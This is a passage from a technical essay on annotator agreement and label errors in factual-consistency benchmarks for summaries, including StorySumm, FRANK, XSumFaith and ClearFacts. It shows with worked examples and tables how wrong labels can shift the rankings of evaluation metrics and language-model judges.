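The levelling off suggests that the workers' errors were not independent. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, 2021) cite a kappa of 0.65 for three of Falke and colleagues' workers. If the classes were equal in size and errors were independent, a majority vote of nine workers of the same quality should have reached about 0.87. The expected value is higher still because most sentences in this experiment were correct. Either many workers made the same mistakes, or the reference labels also contained errors.

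Training annotators may improve labels more than adding votes does. For FRANK, Pagnoni and colleagues accepted only crowd workers who scored above 85% on a qualification test, and kept testing them on artificial errors during the work. The majority label of three workers agreed with one expert's labels at a kappa of 0.86 on 201 data points.

### Reported coefficients

Tang and colleagues list annotator agreement for most of AggreFact's datasets in a single column headed "Kappa". The table below gives five of these entries, with the exact SummEval value taken from the SummEval paper, and adds TofuEval.

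| Dataset | Agreement | Coefficient | What the annotators labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS | 0.34 on XSum, 0.51 on CNN and Daily Mail | Listed as kappa, type not given | Sentences (three crowd workers) |
| CLIFF | 0.35 on XSum, 0.45 on CNN and Daily Mail | Listed as kappa, type not given | Words (two experts) |
| FRANK | 0.53 | Fleiss' kappa | Sentences (three crowd workers) |
| XSumFaith | 0.80 | Fleiss' kappa | Passages (three trained annotators) |
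| SummEval | 0.71 | Krippendorff's alpha | Summaries, rated 1 to 5 (three experts) |
| TofuEval | 0.42 on interviews, 0.34 on council meetings | Cohen's kappa | Sentences (two linguists) |

The agreement values come from different coefficients, units and stages of the work, so they do not show that XSumFaith has the best labels or that TofuEval has some of the worst.

Even the type of coefficient is not always clear. *SummEval* calls its result a kappa, although it used Krippendorff's alpha. Two later analyses calculated the experts' agreement separately for each quality rated. For consistency, *Rating Roulette* found an alpha of 0.80 among the three experts, and *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found an average of 0.75 when comparing each expert with the median of the other two.

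The values for FRANK and XSumFaith match the ones that Laban and colleagues calculated for SummaC but differ from the figures in the original papers. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.67 to 0.73 for XSumFaith, depending on who or what wrote the summaries. It classifies each word as faithful, an intrinsic error or an extrinsic error. SummaC merges the two kinds of error, which removes one source of disagreement and may explain its higher value.

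For FRANK, Pagnoni and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58 on 4,942 sentences, and Lee and colleagues calculated an alpha of 0.63. Pagnoni and colleagues also report that 91% of annotators agreed with the majority. The share of sentences with a unanimous vote is lower, because a split vote among three people has only one dissenter. If 9% of all votes were dissents, about 27% of the sentences had a split vote.

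Measured agreement can depend heavily on the unit being compared. Suppose one annotator marks "backed the decision" as the error in the swimming-pool summary, and another marks only "backed". They agree that the summary is inconsistent but disagree about two of its twelve words, which gives a word-level Cohen's kappa of 0.43.

Agreement also depends on the texts. Lee and colleagues used the same procedure throughout and measured alphas from 0.42 for medical literature to 0.78 for everyday conversations and how-to articles. Agreement was generally lower on long or technical texts.

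Agreement also rises when researchers leave out the difficult cases. In *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (2023), three annotators compared the factuality of summaries by choosing "win", "loss", equally good or equally bad. Fleiss' kappa was 0.31, but it rose to 0.62 when the calculation excluded every comparison that any annotator had judged equally good or equally bad.

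TofuEval's coefficients measure agreement before the researchers reviewed the labels. The researchers removed false alarms, so the published labels should be better than a kappa of 0.34 or 0.42 suggests, but they did not look for errors that the linguists had missed.

Researchers have no agreed standard for what counts as a good value either. Maynez and colleagues use a common scale on which values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* requires 0.667 for "moderate" agreement and 0.8 for "strong". A value of 0.65 is therefore substantial on the first scale but less than moderate on the second.

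A low agreement value may also be acceptable for some purposes, such as ranking summarizers. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) uses alpha to measure the reliability of judgements about individual summaries, and split-half reliability to measure the reliability of summarizer rankings. Split-half reliability divides the annotations into two halves and compares the rankings they produce. The rankings can match even when alpha is low, because random errors partly cancel out over many summaries.

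### Why annotators disagree

Annotators may disagree because someone was careless, because the instructions were unclear, or because the item is ambiguous. Each of these lowers kappa and needs a different remedy, but kappa does not show which is responsible.

Two groups of annotators can agree equally often but produce labels that are not equally repeatable. Suppose both groups label summaries from two equally common classes. In the first group, each annotator makes careless mistakes on 5.3% of summaries, independently of the others. In the second, everyone judges 80% of the summaries perfectly, but the other 20% are so ambiguous that each label is effectively a coin toss. Both groups have a raw agreement of 90% and a kappa of 0.80. If three new annotators repeated the work, the majority label would change on 1.6% of summaries in the first group and 10% in the second.

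With three annotators, even the share of summaries with split votes is the same in both groups, at 15%. Five annotators would reveal the difference, because votes would split three to two on 2.5% of the careless group's summaries and 12.5% of the other group's.

Repeated tests with known answers, like those for FRANK, can identify careless annotators. Problems with instructions are easier to find if annotators explain their decisions, as the linguists did for *TofuEval*. Agreement among the linguists improved after the researchers gave feedback based on these explanations and clarified the guidelines.

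*FEQA* (2020) had a similar problem in a pilot study, where crowd workers often disagreed about incoherent sentences. It was unclear whether a sentence that makes no sense is unfaithful. The researchers replaced the single question with a series of questions that first separates meaningless sentences and minor grammatical errors from sentences with wrong information.

Annotators can also follow different conventions without making mistakes. For *Towards objectively evaluating the quality of generated medical summaries* (2021), three evaluators listed the facts in medical notes. Two of them split the text into smaller facts than the third did. Agreement on the number of facts was low, but agreement on the quality scores calculated from those facts was very high.

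Real ambiguity is harder to establish. In *MAPLE* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026), two annotators independently assigned the sentences of the same 20 medical abstracts to 16 topics, such as a trial's funding or its comparator (the treatment used for comparison). This task differs from judging consistency, but it separates the causes of disagreement unusually well. The average kappa was 0.80. It was at least 0.93 for blinding, funding and registration, but only 0.44 for the comparator.

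Chu and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the difficulty of the task, not to annotator error. They explain that some trials test combinations of drugs, and the abstract does not always make clear which group is the comparison group. General carelessness cannot easily explain the pattern, because the same people worked on the same abstracts under the same guidelines. Class sizes alone cannot explain it either, since sentences about funding or registration are rare too. With only 20 abstracts, the exact kappa is uncertain.

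A more detailed guideline might still have raised agreement, for example by defining the comparator as whichever group receives fewer drugs, but the abstracts would have been just as ambiguous. The same can happen with consistency labels. The article about the swimming pool reports that repairs would have cost £400,000, and a summary might add that the council wanted to save money. Most readers would draw that inference, although the article does not state it. If the guidelines told annotators to reject every unstated inference, they could agree perfectly, and a metric that accepted this one would lose credit for a defensible answer.

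### When annotators agree on the wrong label

Two annotators can give the same label for different reasons, and kappa counts this as full agreement. In one example from Ramprasad and colleagues' news data, a summary names the author of a prize-winning book as Jeffrey Silberman and describes the prize as being for the best book in the English language. One linguist recorded only the first name as an error, and the other recorded only the description of the prize, though both objections are reasonable.

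In the other example, the summary sentence concerns Loretta Lynch's nomination as US attorney general. Both linguists labelled it inconsistent. One objected that her confirmation was still in limbo, and the other that the source did not mention the year of her nomination. But the source, as printed in the paper, contains the summary sentence word for word, including the year.

Annotators can also agree with each other while applying the wrong standard. *Rating Roulette* found that SummEval's crowd workers had alphas of 0.48 to 0.51 with each other, depending on the quality they were rating. Alpha between the crowd workers and the experts was never above 0.25. The crowd workers were evidently responding to something in the summaries other than what the experts were rating. In one example from *SummEval*, the experts lowered a summary's fluency rating for its errors, while the crowd workers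 treated the same errors as factual inconsistencies.

FRANK and XSumFaith can be compared as whole labelling projects because both cover XSum articles and the same four types of summarizer. Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in 92% of FRANK's XSum summaries, and 90% of XSumFaith's summaries are labelled inconsistent in SummaC. Despite these similar rates, 98 of the summaries that appear in both datasets have opposite labels.

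FRANK contains 1,000 XSum summaries, so the two datasets share at most 1,000, and their labels conflict on at least 9.8% of the shared summaries. Labels assigned at random with the same frequencies would conflict on about 17%. If the shared summaries have roughly the same class proportions as the full datasets, kappa between the two projects is at most about 0.41, compared with 0.53 and 0.80 within the projects.

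For a majority vote of three annotators, the simple error formula gives error rates of 5.0% for FRANK and 0.8% for XSumFaith, so the two sets of labels should conflict on less than 6% of summaries. They conflict more often than that, probably because of differences between the projects, which agreement within each project cannot measure.

One difference between FRANK and XSumFaith is the labelling rule. *TRUE* and SummaC both use a majority vote for FRANK, so an XSum summary, which has only one sentence, is labelled inconsistent if at least two of three workers rejected it. For XSumFaith, Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as unfaithful only if all three annotators had marked the same word. Their rule makes 23% of the 2,500 summaries faithful, while SummaC labelled only 10% consistent from the same annotations. About one label in eight therefore depends on how the annotations are converted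 into labels.

The definitions differ too. In FRANK, Pagnoni and colleagues count a sentence as an error if bad grammar makes it meaningless. For XSumFaith, Maynez and colleagues told annotators to judge only whether the source supported the content, and asked about incoherence separately. In that task, all three annotators found incoherent words in 10% to 20% of the summaries from each summarizer. A garbled summary can therefore be labeled inconsistent in FRANK and consistent in XSumFaith even if every annotator followed the instructions.

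Tang and colleagues resolved these conflicts in AggreFact, but SummaC includes both datasets unchanged, so any verdict on one of these summaries contradicts one of its two labels.

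## When wrong labels change a ranking and when they do not

Wrong labels change the ranking of metrics only if they favour some metrics over others and the gaps between metrics are small enough for that advantage to reverse their order. The missed errors in StorySumm, DeFacto and RAGTruth leave little doubt that some labels are wrong, but it is much less clear whether the wrong labels favour particular metrics. If they don't, the expected order by balanced accuracy stays the same, however small the gaps are.

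### What random label errors do

Now let a be the share of "consistent" labels that are wrong, and b the share of "inconsistent" labels that are wrong. Assume that a metric treats mislabelled summaries like any others of their true class. It then accepts good summaries at its true positive rate (TPR) and bad ones at its false positive rate (FPR), whatever their labels. The shares it accepts are

- among summaries labelled consistent: (1 − a) × TPR + a × FPR
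- among summaries labelled inconsistent: b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR

The difference between these shares is (1 − a − b) × (TPR − FPR). Since balanced accuracy is 1/2 plus half the difference between the two rates,

observed balanced accuracy − 1/2 = (1 − a − b) × (true balanced accuracy − 1/2)

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues proved an equivalent formula in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015), a study of how to train classifiers on faulty labels. The factor (1 − a − b) depends only on the labels, so it is the same for every metric. As long as a + b is below 1, all scores move towards 50 and their expected order stays the same.

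In an earlier example, an annotator missed 40% of the errors in 300 bad summaries and wrongly flagged 5% of 700 good ones. Of the 785 summaries labeled good, 120 were bad (a = 0.15), and of the 215 labeled bad, 35 were good (b = 0.16), so the factor is 0.68. A perfect metric would score 84, and metrics with true scores of 80 and 75 would score 70.5 and 67.1.

ROC-AUC follows the same formula. Suppose we draw one summary labelled consistent and one labelled inconsistent. Both labels are right with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and the metric then ranks the pair as labelled with probability equal to its true ROC-AUC. Both are wrong with probability ab, and the chance of ranking the pair as labelled is then one minus the true ROC-AUC. Otherwise, the two summaries belong to the same true class, and the metric has an even chance of ranking them as labelled. Averaging over these cases gives the factor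 (1 − a − b) again.

The formula describes averages over many possible test sets. In any one test set, the worse metric can still score higher by chance, and this is more likely when the gap is smaller. With a factor of 0.68, a benchmark needs about 1/0.68², or 2.2 times, as many summaries to detect the same true difference, if the margin of error for a given test size stays about the same.

### Accuracy and F1 are less robust

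Accuracy and F1 do not have this protection. Suppose a test set has 500 consistent and 500 inconsistent summaries, and annotators miss the errors in a random 200 of the inconsistent ones. Metric A accepts 85% of the consistent summaries and rejects 90% of the inconsistent ones. Metric B accepts 95% of the consistent summaries and rejects 70% of the inconsistent ones.

| Score | A, true labels | B, true labels | A, recorded labels | B, recorded labels |
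|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.5 | 82.5 | 71.5 | 74.5 |
| F1 | 87.2 | 84.4 | 75.7 | 80.8 |
| Balanced accuracy | 87.5 | 82.5 | 76.8 | 73.2 |

Metric A scores higher than metric B on all three measures with the true labels, but lower on accuracy and F1 with the recorded ones. Of the 200 bad summaries labelled consistent, B accepts 60 and A accepts 20, and the recorded labels count these acceptances as correct. B benefits because it accepts more summaries of every kind. Neither metric's decisions are related to the annotators' mistakes.

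Menon and colleagues considered every score that is a weighted sum of the two error rates, with weights that may depend on class sizes. They show that only scores that weight the two rates equally, as balanced accuracy does, keep a straight-line relationship with their true values under every combination of a and b.

Label errors leave the expected ranking by accuracy unchanged in one special case. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, assume that every label is correct with the same probability q, regardless of the true class or the classifiers' answers. The expected gap in measured accuracy is then (2q − 1) times the true gap, so the order stays the same if q is above 0.5. With q = 0.8, a five-point lead shrinks to three points.

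Dorner and Hardt proved that, with a fixed labelling budget and a large enough test set, labelling each example once identifies the better of two classifiers more often than taking majority votes on fewer examples. Suppose a benchmark builder can either label 1,000 summaries three times each or label 3,000 summaries once. At q = 0.8, a majority vote of three is right 90% of the time, which makes the expected gap 1.32 times as large as with single labels. But tripling the number of summaries shrinks the margin of error by a factor of √3, or 1.73, which more than makes up for the smaller gap. The proof also covers some label errors that are related to the classifiers' errors, but not errors that systematically favour the worse classifier.

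### A test on StorySumm

StorySumm's two sets of labels can be used to check whether metrics treat mislabelled summaries like any others. The sentence-level workers missed the errors in 25 of the 61 summaries they accepted, so a is 0.41, and b is 0 because the merged labels keep all of their rejections. If the metrics' outputs were unrelated to the workers' mistakes, each metric's distance from 50 under the original labels should be 59% of its true size.

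Subbiah and colleagues tested eight automatic methods on all 96 summaries. The best was FABLES, in which ChatGPT splits a summary into claims and GPT-4 checks each one. The summary counts as inconsistent if any claim is unsupported. In six other methods, GPT-4, Claude 3 or the open model Mixtral judged the whole summary, either directly or after writing out reasoning. The eighth was a MiniCheck model. The last two columns below, calculated from the published percentages, show how many of the 35 errors the workers had found, and of the 25 they had missed, each method flagged.

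| Method | Score on merged labels | Predicted score on original labels | Actual score on original labels | Found errors flagged (of 35) | Missed errors flagged (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FABLES | 65.3 | 59.0 | 67.1 | 24 | 11 |
| GPT-4, direct | 57.8 | 54.6 | 63.0 | 16 | 5 |
| Claude 3, reasoning | 56.1 | 53.6 | 59.8 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude 3, direct | 54.2 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 5 | 0 |
| Mixtral, direct | 53.3 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 3 | 1 |
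| GPT-4, reasoning | 52.8 | 51.6 | 56.3 | 5 | 0 |
| Mixtral, reasoning | 52.5 | 51.5 | 52.0 | 2 | 1 |
| MiniCheck | 46.9 | 48.2 | 45.9 | 27 | 21 |

The prediction fails for most methods. FABLES should have lost about six points on the original labels but scored almost two points higher, and GPT-4's direct verdicts gained five points instead of losing three. Both methods tended to miss the same errors as the workers. FABLES flagged 69% of the errors that the workers had found but only 44% of those they had missed. For GPT-4, the figures were 46% and 20%. GPT-4 also wrongly flagged 19% of the 36 consistent summaries, so it could hardly tell summaries with missed errors from consistent ones.

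A shared blind spot raises a metric's score on faulty labels twice over. The metric gets credit for accepting bad summaries that the annotators also accepted. It also faces an easier test on the "inconsistent" class, which contains only errors that the annotators noticed. When b is 0, the combined effect is

actual score − predicted score = c × (share of found errors flagged − share of missed errors flagged)

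where c = ½ × (1 − (1 − a) × w), and w is the share of all errors that the annotators found. In StorySumm w is 35/60, so c is 0.33. For FABLES the difference between the two shares is 25 points, which adds eight to its score. MiniCheck flagged slightly more of the missed errors than of the found ones, so it lost two points. It is a poor guide to careful reading, though, as it rejected 82% of all the summaries and did worse than guessing on both sets of labels.

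The effect does not disappear when few labels are wrong. If only 10% of the summaries had contained an error and the workers had missed the same proportion of them, *a* would be just 0.04, and the basic formula would predict almost no change in the scores. But *c* would still be 0.22, because the benchmark would still test metrics mainly on the errors that people notice.

This test uses a small sample, and the 25-point difference for FABLES has a margin of error of about 25 points. All seven methods based on general language models differ in the same direction, but their results are not independent, because they judged the same summaries and several use the same model. GPT-4 also suggested some of the errors that later annotators confirmed. That probably made the missed errors easier for GPT-4 to detect than errors found independently, so the true blind spot may be larger.

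Medical researchers face the same problem when no test for a disease is fully reliable. For typhoid, blood culture gives almost no false alarms but misses about half of all cases. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang et al., 2015) considers a hypothetical new test that detects 80% of cases and gives the right answer for 90% of people without the disease, so its true balanced accuracy is 85. The paper assumes that 20% of patients have typhoid. The new test would then score 81 against blood culture if the two tests' misses were unrelated, but 92 if it detected every case that the culture detected. Its score therefore depends heavily on how much the two tests' misses overlap, which a comparison with blood culture alone cannot measure.

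### Which metrics changed places in StorySumm

Shared blind spots change the ranking only if some metrics share them more than others. FABLES and GPT-4's direct verdicts gained almost equally from them, so the gap between the two, which was 7.5 points on the merged labels, was 4.1 on the original ones, close to the 4.4 that the basic formula predicts.

Over a quarter of the labels changed, but FABLES stayed first and only one of the 28 pairs among the eight methods changed order. GPT-4 with reasoning beat Mixtral's direct verdicts by 2.8 points on the original labels and trailed them by half a point on the merged ones.

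Two more metrics, AlignScore and UniEval, are models trained on a mixture of related tasks, and both need a threshold. Subbiah and colleagues tuned the thresholds on the 33 validation summaries and reported results for the other 63 separately. On those 63, FABLES again led under both sets of labels. AlignScore's verdicts were the same under both sets, but its score rose from 49.9 to 54.6 and its rank from eighth of ten to third. The score for GPT-4's direct verdicts fell from 59.2 to 52.9.

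AlignScore and GPT-4 each flagged six of the 20 errors that the workers had found in these summaries. Of the 15 errors the workers had missed, AlignScore flagged six and GPT-4 only one. Under the original labels, all six counted against AlignScore. AlignScore's final lead over GPT-4 is under two points and may be due to chance, but the reversal shows how a metric can rank lower because it finds errors that annotators overlooked.

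UniEval's score on the 63 summaries rose from 45.4 to 54.3 with the merged labels only because Subbiah and colleagues also retuned its threshold to those labels. With the old threshold, UniEval scores 45.4 on both sets of labels. The retuning reduced the share of summaries that UniEval accepted from 59% to 24%. Subbiah and colleagues count it among the metrics that improved on the merged labels.

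The threshold also determines which metric leads on the validation summaries. On the original labels, UniEval was first with 68.9 and FABLES was fifth with 61.7. With the same verdicts scored against the merged labels, FABLES leads with 65.3 and UniEval falls to 59.5. Retuning the threshold raises UniEval to 69.2 and puts it first again. Only eight of the 33 summaries are consistent under the merged labels, so the verdict on one of them changes a metric's score by six points.

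The largest change concerned the human experts. When Subbiah and colleagues scored their own expert verdicts as they would a metric's, the experts got 68.7 on the original labels, 1.6 points above FABLES, so a reader could have concluded that FABLES was about as good as an expert. On the merged labels, the experts scored 85.8 and led by more than 20 points.

That comparison is partly circular, because every summary that the experts rejected counts as inconsistent in the merged set. The experts therefore could not raise a false alarm, which guaranteed half of their score. Four of the summaries count as inconsistent only because of the experts. If those four were actually consistent, the experts would score about 80 and FABLES at most 69, so the experts' lead does not depend on the errors that only they recorded. Some circularity remains, however, because the same research team reviewed the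 objections from the GPT-4-assisted workers.

### How few wrong labels can reverse a small lead

Wrong labels can change the gap in accuracy between two metrics only where the metrics disagree. Suppose the better metric alone is right on 12% of the test set and the worse one alone on 8%, for a true lead of four points. In Dorner and Hardt's model, the expected measured lead is

(2q_b − 1) × 12 − (2q_w − 1) × 8

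where q_b is the share of correct labels among the summaries that only the better metric gets right, and q_w is the share among those that only the worse one gets right. If q_b is 0.7 and q_w is 0.9, the result is −1.6, and the worse metric wins. The wrong labels responsible make up just 4.4% of the test set.

In the worst case, even fewer wrong labels can change a ranking. If only the better metric judges a summary correctly, a wrong label on that summary counts as an error for the better metric and a correct answer for its rival. Wrong labels on 2% of the test set can therefore erase a lead of four percentage points in accuracy, and 0.5% can erase a lead of one. Balanced accuracy can be even more sensitive if the wrong labels are in a small class.

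The first five systems on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard were within one point of each other in November 2026. Laban and colleagues had found at least 6% of the labels wrong in AggreFact's newest summaries, which make up two of the benchmark's eleven datasets. That is easily enough to change the order of these five if the errors favour some of them, but nobody can tell whether they do from the scores alone. A ten-point lead is much safer, because reversing it would require at least 5% of the test set to be mislabelled and the errors to strongly favour the leading system.

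Dorner and Hardt regard label errors that favour the worse classifier as unusual. They reason that a good classifier fails mainly on difficult examples, where annotators also make more mistakes, so q_b should be at least as high as q_w. This is plausible when the same examples are difficult for metrics and annotators, but less so when a metric is better because it detects details that annotators skip. In that case, the labels are wrong most often on the examples that only the better metric gets right, as happened with AlignScore and GPT-4 on the 63 StorySumm summaries.

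### When metrics and labels depend on the same cues

Labels and metrics can also agree because both are affected by something that has little to do with correctness. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with methods that estimate how uncertain a language model is about its answers. Researchers rank these methods by how well their scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and they often use a program to label the answers. Santilli and colleagues compared eight methods on four question-answering datasets, changing only the labeling program.

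ROUGE-L F1, a common choice for labelling answers as correct or incorrect, measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, in the same order. A correct answer in a long sentence shares a smaller proportion of its words with a short reference, so ROUGE-L often marks it wrong. Several of the uncertainty methods also give longer answers higher uncertainty, so these wrong labels made them look better at detecting errors than they were. Even answer length, in words or characters, was competitive with the uncertainty methods when used as an uncertainty score. When language models supplied the labels instead, the length scores ranked last. The language models' labels also agreed best with human judgements of 450 answers.

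*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) avoids the problem by using questions whose answer is a single number or letter. A program that only compares the final answer with the key should not treat long responses differently, the paper explains, unless they more often end without a readable answer. Consistency labels for summaries have no such answer key.

For summaries, an obvious cue is copying. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, measured "density", which is roughly the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its source. On SummEval's ratings, density correlated with human scores about as well as DAE did, and better than FactCC did. DAE and FactCC both correlated much more strongly with density (0.76 and 0.59) than with the human scores (0.38 and 0.36).

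Density and the two metrics ranked about 80% of pairs of summarizers in the same order as the human ratings. Among summarizers that copied little and had high ratings, each ranked about 40% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. Durmus and colleagues then trained a metric whose internal representation could not be used to predict density. It correctly ranked 85% of all pairs and 59% of pairs in that subset.

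A metric that rewards copying can score well on this dataset even when the labels are correct, because copied sentences are more likely to be consistent. Part of its score is justified, even if the metric would fail on other datasets. Label quality becomes part of the problem if annotators also trust familiar wording and check copied passages less carefully.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 consistent and 500 inconsistent summaries. Half of the inconsistent summaries are mostly copied from the source, and the other half are freely worded. Annotators miss the errors in 60% of the mostly copied ones but in only 20% of the freely worded ones. Metrics C and D both accept 80% of the consistent summaries. Metric C rejects 70% of inconsistent summaries of either kind. Metric D scores copied text as more consistent, so it rejects 95% of the freely worded inconsistent summaries but only 35% of the mostly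 copied ones.

| | Balanced accuracy, true labels | Balanced accuracy, recorded labels |
|---|---|---|
| Metric C | 75.0 | 67.9 |
| Metric D | 72.5 | 73.2 |

The annotators miss 200 errors, as many as in the example of metrics A and B. Balanced accuracy ranked A and B correctly, but it gets the order wrong here because the missed errors are concentrated where D is weakest. D even scores higher than it would with perfect labels.

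Experiments with altered summaries show that some metrics depend strongly on irrelevant cues. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were common in highly rated summaries and found phrases such as "the document discusses". When they added this phrase to other summaries, the scores of SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck rose by about 0.10 to 0.15, as much as when a person corrected a real error, even though the phrase adds no information about the content. In one extreme case, it raised MiniCheck's score for a claim about water from 0.005 to 0.49. The ratings from a prompted GPT-4o-mini hardly changed.

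Ramprasad and Wallace also trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features alone. They called a summary easy if the classifier predicted its label correctly and confidently, and hard if the classifier predicted the wrong label without especially high uncertainty. All six metrics they tested had a lower ROC-AUC on the hard summaries than on the easy ones. They suggest that metrics may rely on superficial cues instead of comparing the texts closely.

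Wrong labels could produce part of the same drop. If an annotator mistakenly labels a summary inconsistent when it both looks and is consistent, the classifier's correct prediction counts as wrong, and the summary can end up in the hard group. A metric that correctly scores the summary as consistent will then be marked wrong too. The hard group therefore probably contains more than its share of mislabelled summaries. Only rechecking the summaries against their sources could distinguish metric errors from annotation errors.

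## Rankings before and after labels were corrected

StorySumm has only 96 summaries of one kind of text. Other researchers have corrected labels in the main collections and ranked the same metrics again. They all used language models to choose which labels people should check, and this choice influenced which metrics gained.

### ClearFacts and GrayFacts

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) used 1,749 claims from 14 datasets: the 11 in LLM-AggreFact plus SciFact (scientific claims), Hover (claims that combine facts from several documents) and CoverBench (claims about tables and other complex sources). The claims were split evenly between the two labels. A language model had first discarded about 42% of the candidates because they were opinions or lacked context, for example by saying "he" without naming the person.

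Four language models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) then judged every claim and explained their verdicts. At least one model contradicted the recorded label on 40% of the claims. GPT-4o-mini checked whether the reasoning behind these verdicts was complete, coherent and sound. The 344 claims with reasoning that passed all three tests went to human review.

Two of the researchers read each claim, its document and the model's reasoning, then judged whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable. If both accepted the reasoning and saw nothing debatable, the recorded label counted as wrong. If both rejected it and saw nothing debatable, the claim counted as a model error. All other claims counted as ambiguous. After a second look at conflicting answers, there were 117 wrong labels, 68 model errors and 159 ambiguous claims.

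In one ambiguous item, the betting company Paddy Power deleted a tweet and explained that it was a joke and meant no offence. The claim is that the company apologized. Other cases depend on outside knowledge, incomplete information in the document or rounding.

ClearFacts contains the 1,590 unambiguous claims, with the 117 wrong labels corrected. GrayFacts contains the 159 ambiguous claims with their original labels. The table gives macro F1 for nine metrics. R1-Llama and R1-Qwen are versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B trained to reason at length.

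| Metric | Recorded labels | ClearFacts | Rank before and after | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1, 1 | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2, 5 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3, 2 | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4, 3 | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5, 4 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 81.2 | 6, 6 | 7.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 | 79.5 | 7, 7 | 10.6 |
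| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 | 78.1 | 8, 8 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | 9, 9 | 13.5 |

Seo and colleagues conclude that ambiguous and wrong labels can change rankings significantly, but the change in this table is narrow. The squared rank differences add up to 12, so Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 12 / (9 × 80) = 0.90. Only three of the 36 pairs of metrics changed order, and all three include MiniCheck. MiniCheck's exact new place is uncertain, because the metrics in fourth to sixth place are within half a point of each other, while a score on 1,590 claims has a margin of error of about two points.

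MiniCheck's fall in rank also depends on the mix of datasets. On the corrected claims from LLM-AggreFact's eleven datasets, it was still second with 86.7, behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet (88.1) and ahead of o1 (85.4). Its low scores on CoverBench (60.0) and Hover (76.8) brought it down to fifth overall. This result is therefore little reason to stop using MiniCheck to check ordinary summaries.

### Why strong models scored below chance on GrayFacts

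The published scores on GrayFacts, together with the share of claims that each metric accepted, fit only one split of the recorded labels, with 139 inconsistent and 20 consistent. Under that split, o1 matched the recorded label on 15 of the 159 claims, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 54 and MiniCheck on 60. Random guessing would match about half of the labels, far more than o1 did.

The selection procedure for GrayFacts explains the low scores better than Seo and colleagues' suggestion that datasets treat ambiguous cases differently. Such differences would explain scores near chance, but not scores so far below it. A claim could enter GrayFacts only if a strong language model had contradicted its label with plausible reasoning, and similar models tend to contradict the same labels. The GrayFacts column therefore mostly measures how much a metric differs from the four models that selected the claims,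 and it isn't evidence that an 8-billion-parameter Llama handles ambiguity better than o1.

The ambiguous claims also account for much of MiniCheck's fall. MiniCheck matched the labels on 45 more of them than o1 did, a difference equal to 2.6% of the original sample. Its lead over o1 on the recorded labels was only 0.7 points, so removing the ambiguous claims was probably enough to put o1 ahead, even without relabelling.

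### How selection by a model favours that model

Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong. Metrics E and F each judge 85% of the summaries correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the wrong labels. Both have an accuracy of 78% against the recorded labels (0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15).

Reviewers now check every summary on which E contradicts the label, and they make no mistakes. They correct 85 labels. The other 15 wrong labels remain because E made the same mistake as the annotators, so E still gets credit for matching them. F gets credit for only about two of the 15.

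| Labels | Metric E | Metric F |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| Corrected by perfect reviewers | 86.5 | 84.0 |
| Corrected by reviewers who also accept 20% of E's mistaken objections | 89.2 | 82.1 |

Two equally good metrics are now 2.5 points apart, although every correction was right. If E's explanations also lead reviewers to change one in five of the correct labels that differ from its output, the gap grows to seven points. E's score cannot fall under this procedure, because nobody reviews the labels that match its output.

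Seo and colleagues sensibly left the four selecting models out of the ranking. This removes the direct advantage, but similar models can still benefit. Any metric that made exactly the same mistakes as E would also score 86.5 or 89.2 in the example. In the real ranking, o1 comes from the same company as o3-mini, GPT-4o and the judge GPT-4o-mini, and two of the other metrics are based on Llama 3.3.

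The published breakdown suggests that the precaution made little difference. On the LLM-AggreFact claims, correcting the labels raised the scores of the four selecting models by 7.6 to 8.8 points. Six of the nine ranked metrics gained almost as much, 7.3 to 8.1 points. The two best metrics on these claims, MiniCheck and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gained only 5.1 and 5.4 points. If the label errors had been unrelated to the metrics' mistakes, the best metrics should have gained the most.

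The gains may be smaller because the original annotators made some of the same mistakes as MiniCheck and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or because the review missed errors that the annotators shared with the models used to select claims. Scores alone cannot separate these explanations. It would help to have people who had seen no model output check a random sample of the 1,405 unreviewed claims.

The reviewers were not fully independent of the models either. Before deciding, they read a model's argument that the label was wrong, and their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT but warned them not to trust it fully.

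They would also have reviewed different claims if a different model had selected them. Godbole and Jia compared the claims that GPT-4-turbo and a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model rejected on LLM-AggreFact's validation data, which they split into 14 datasets. The two metrics had similar average scores, but on five of the datasets, fewer than half of the claims rejected by at least one metric were rejected by both.

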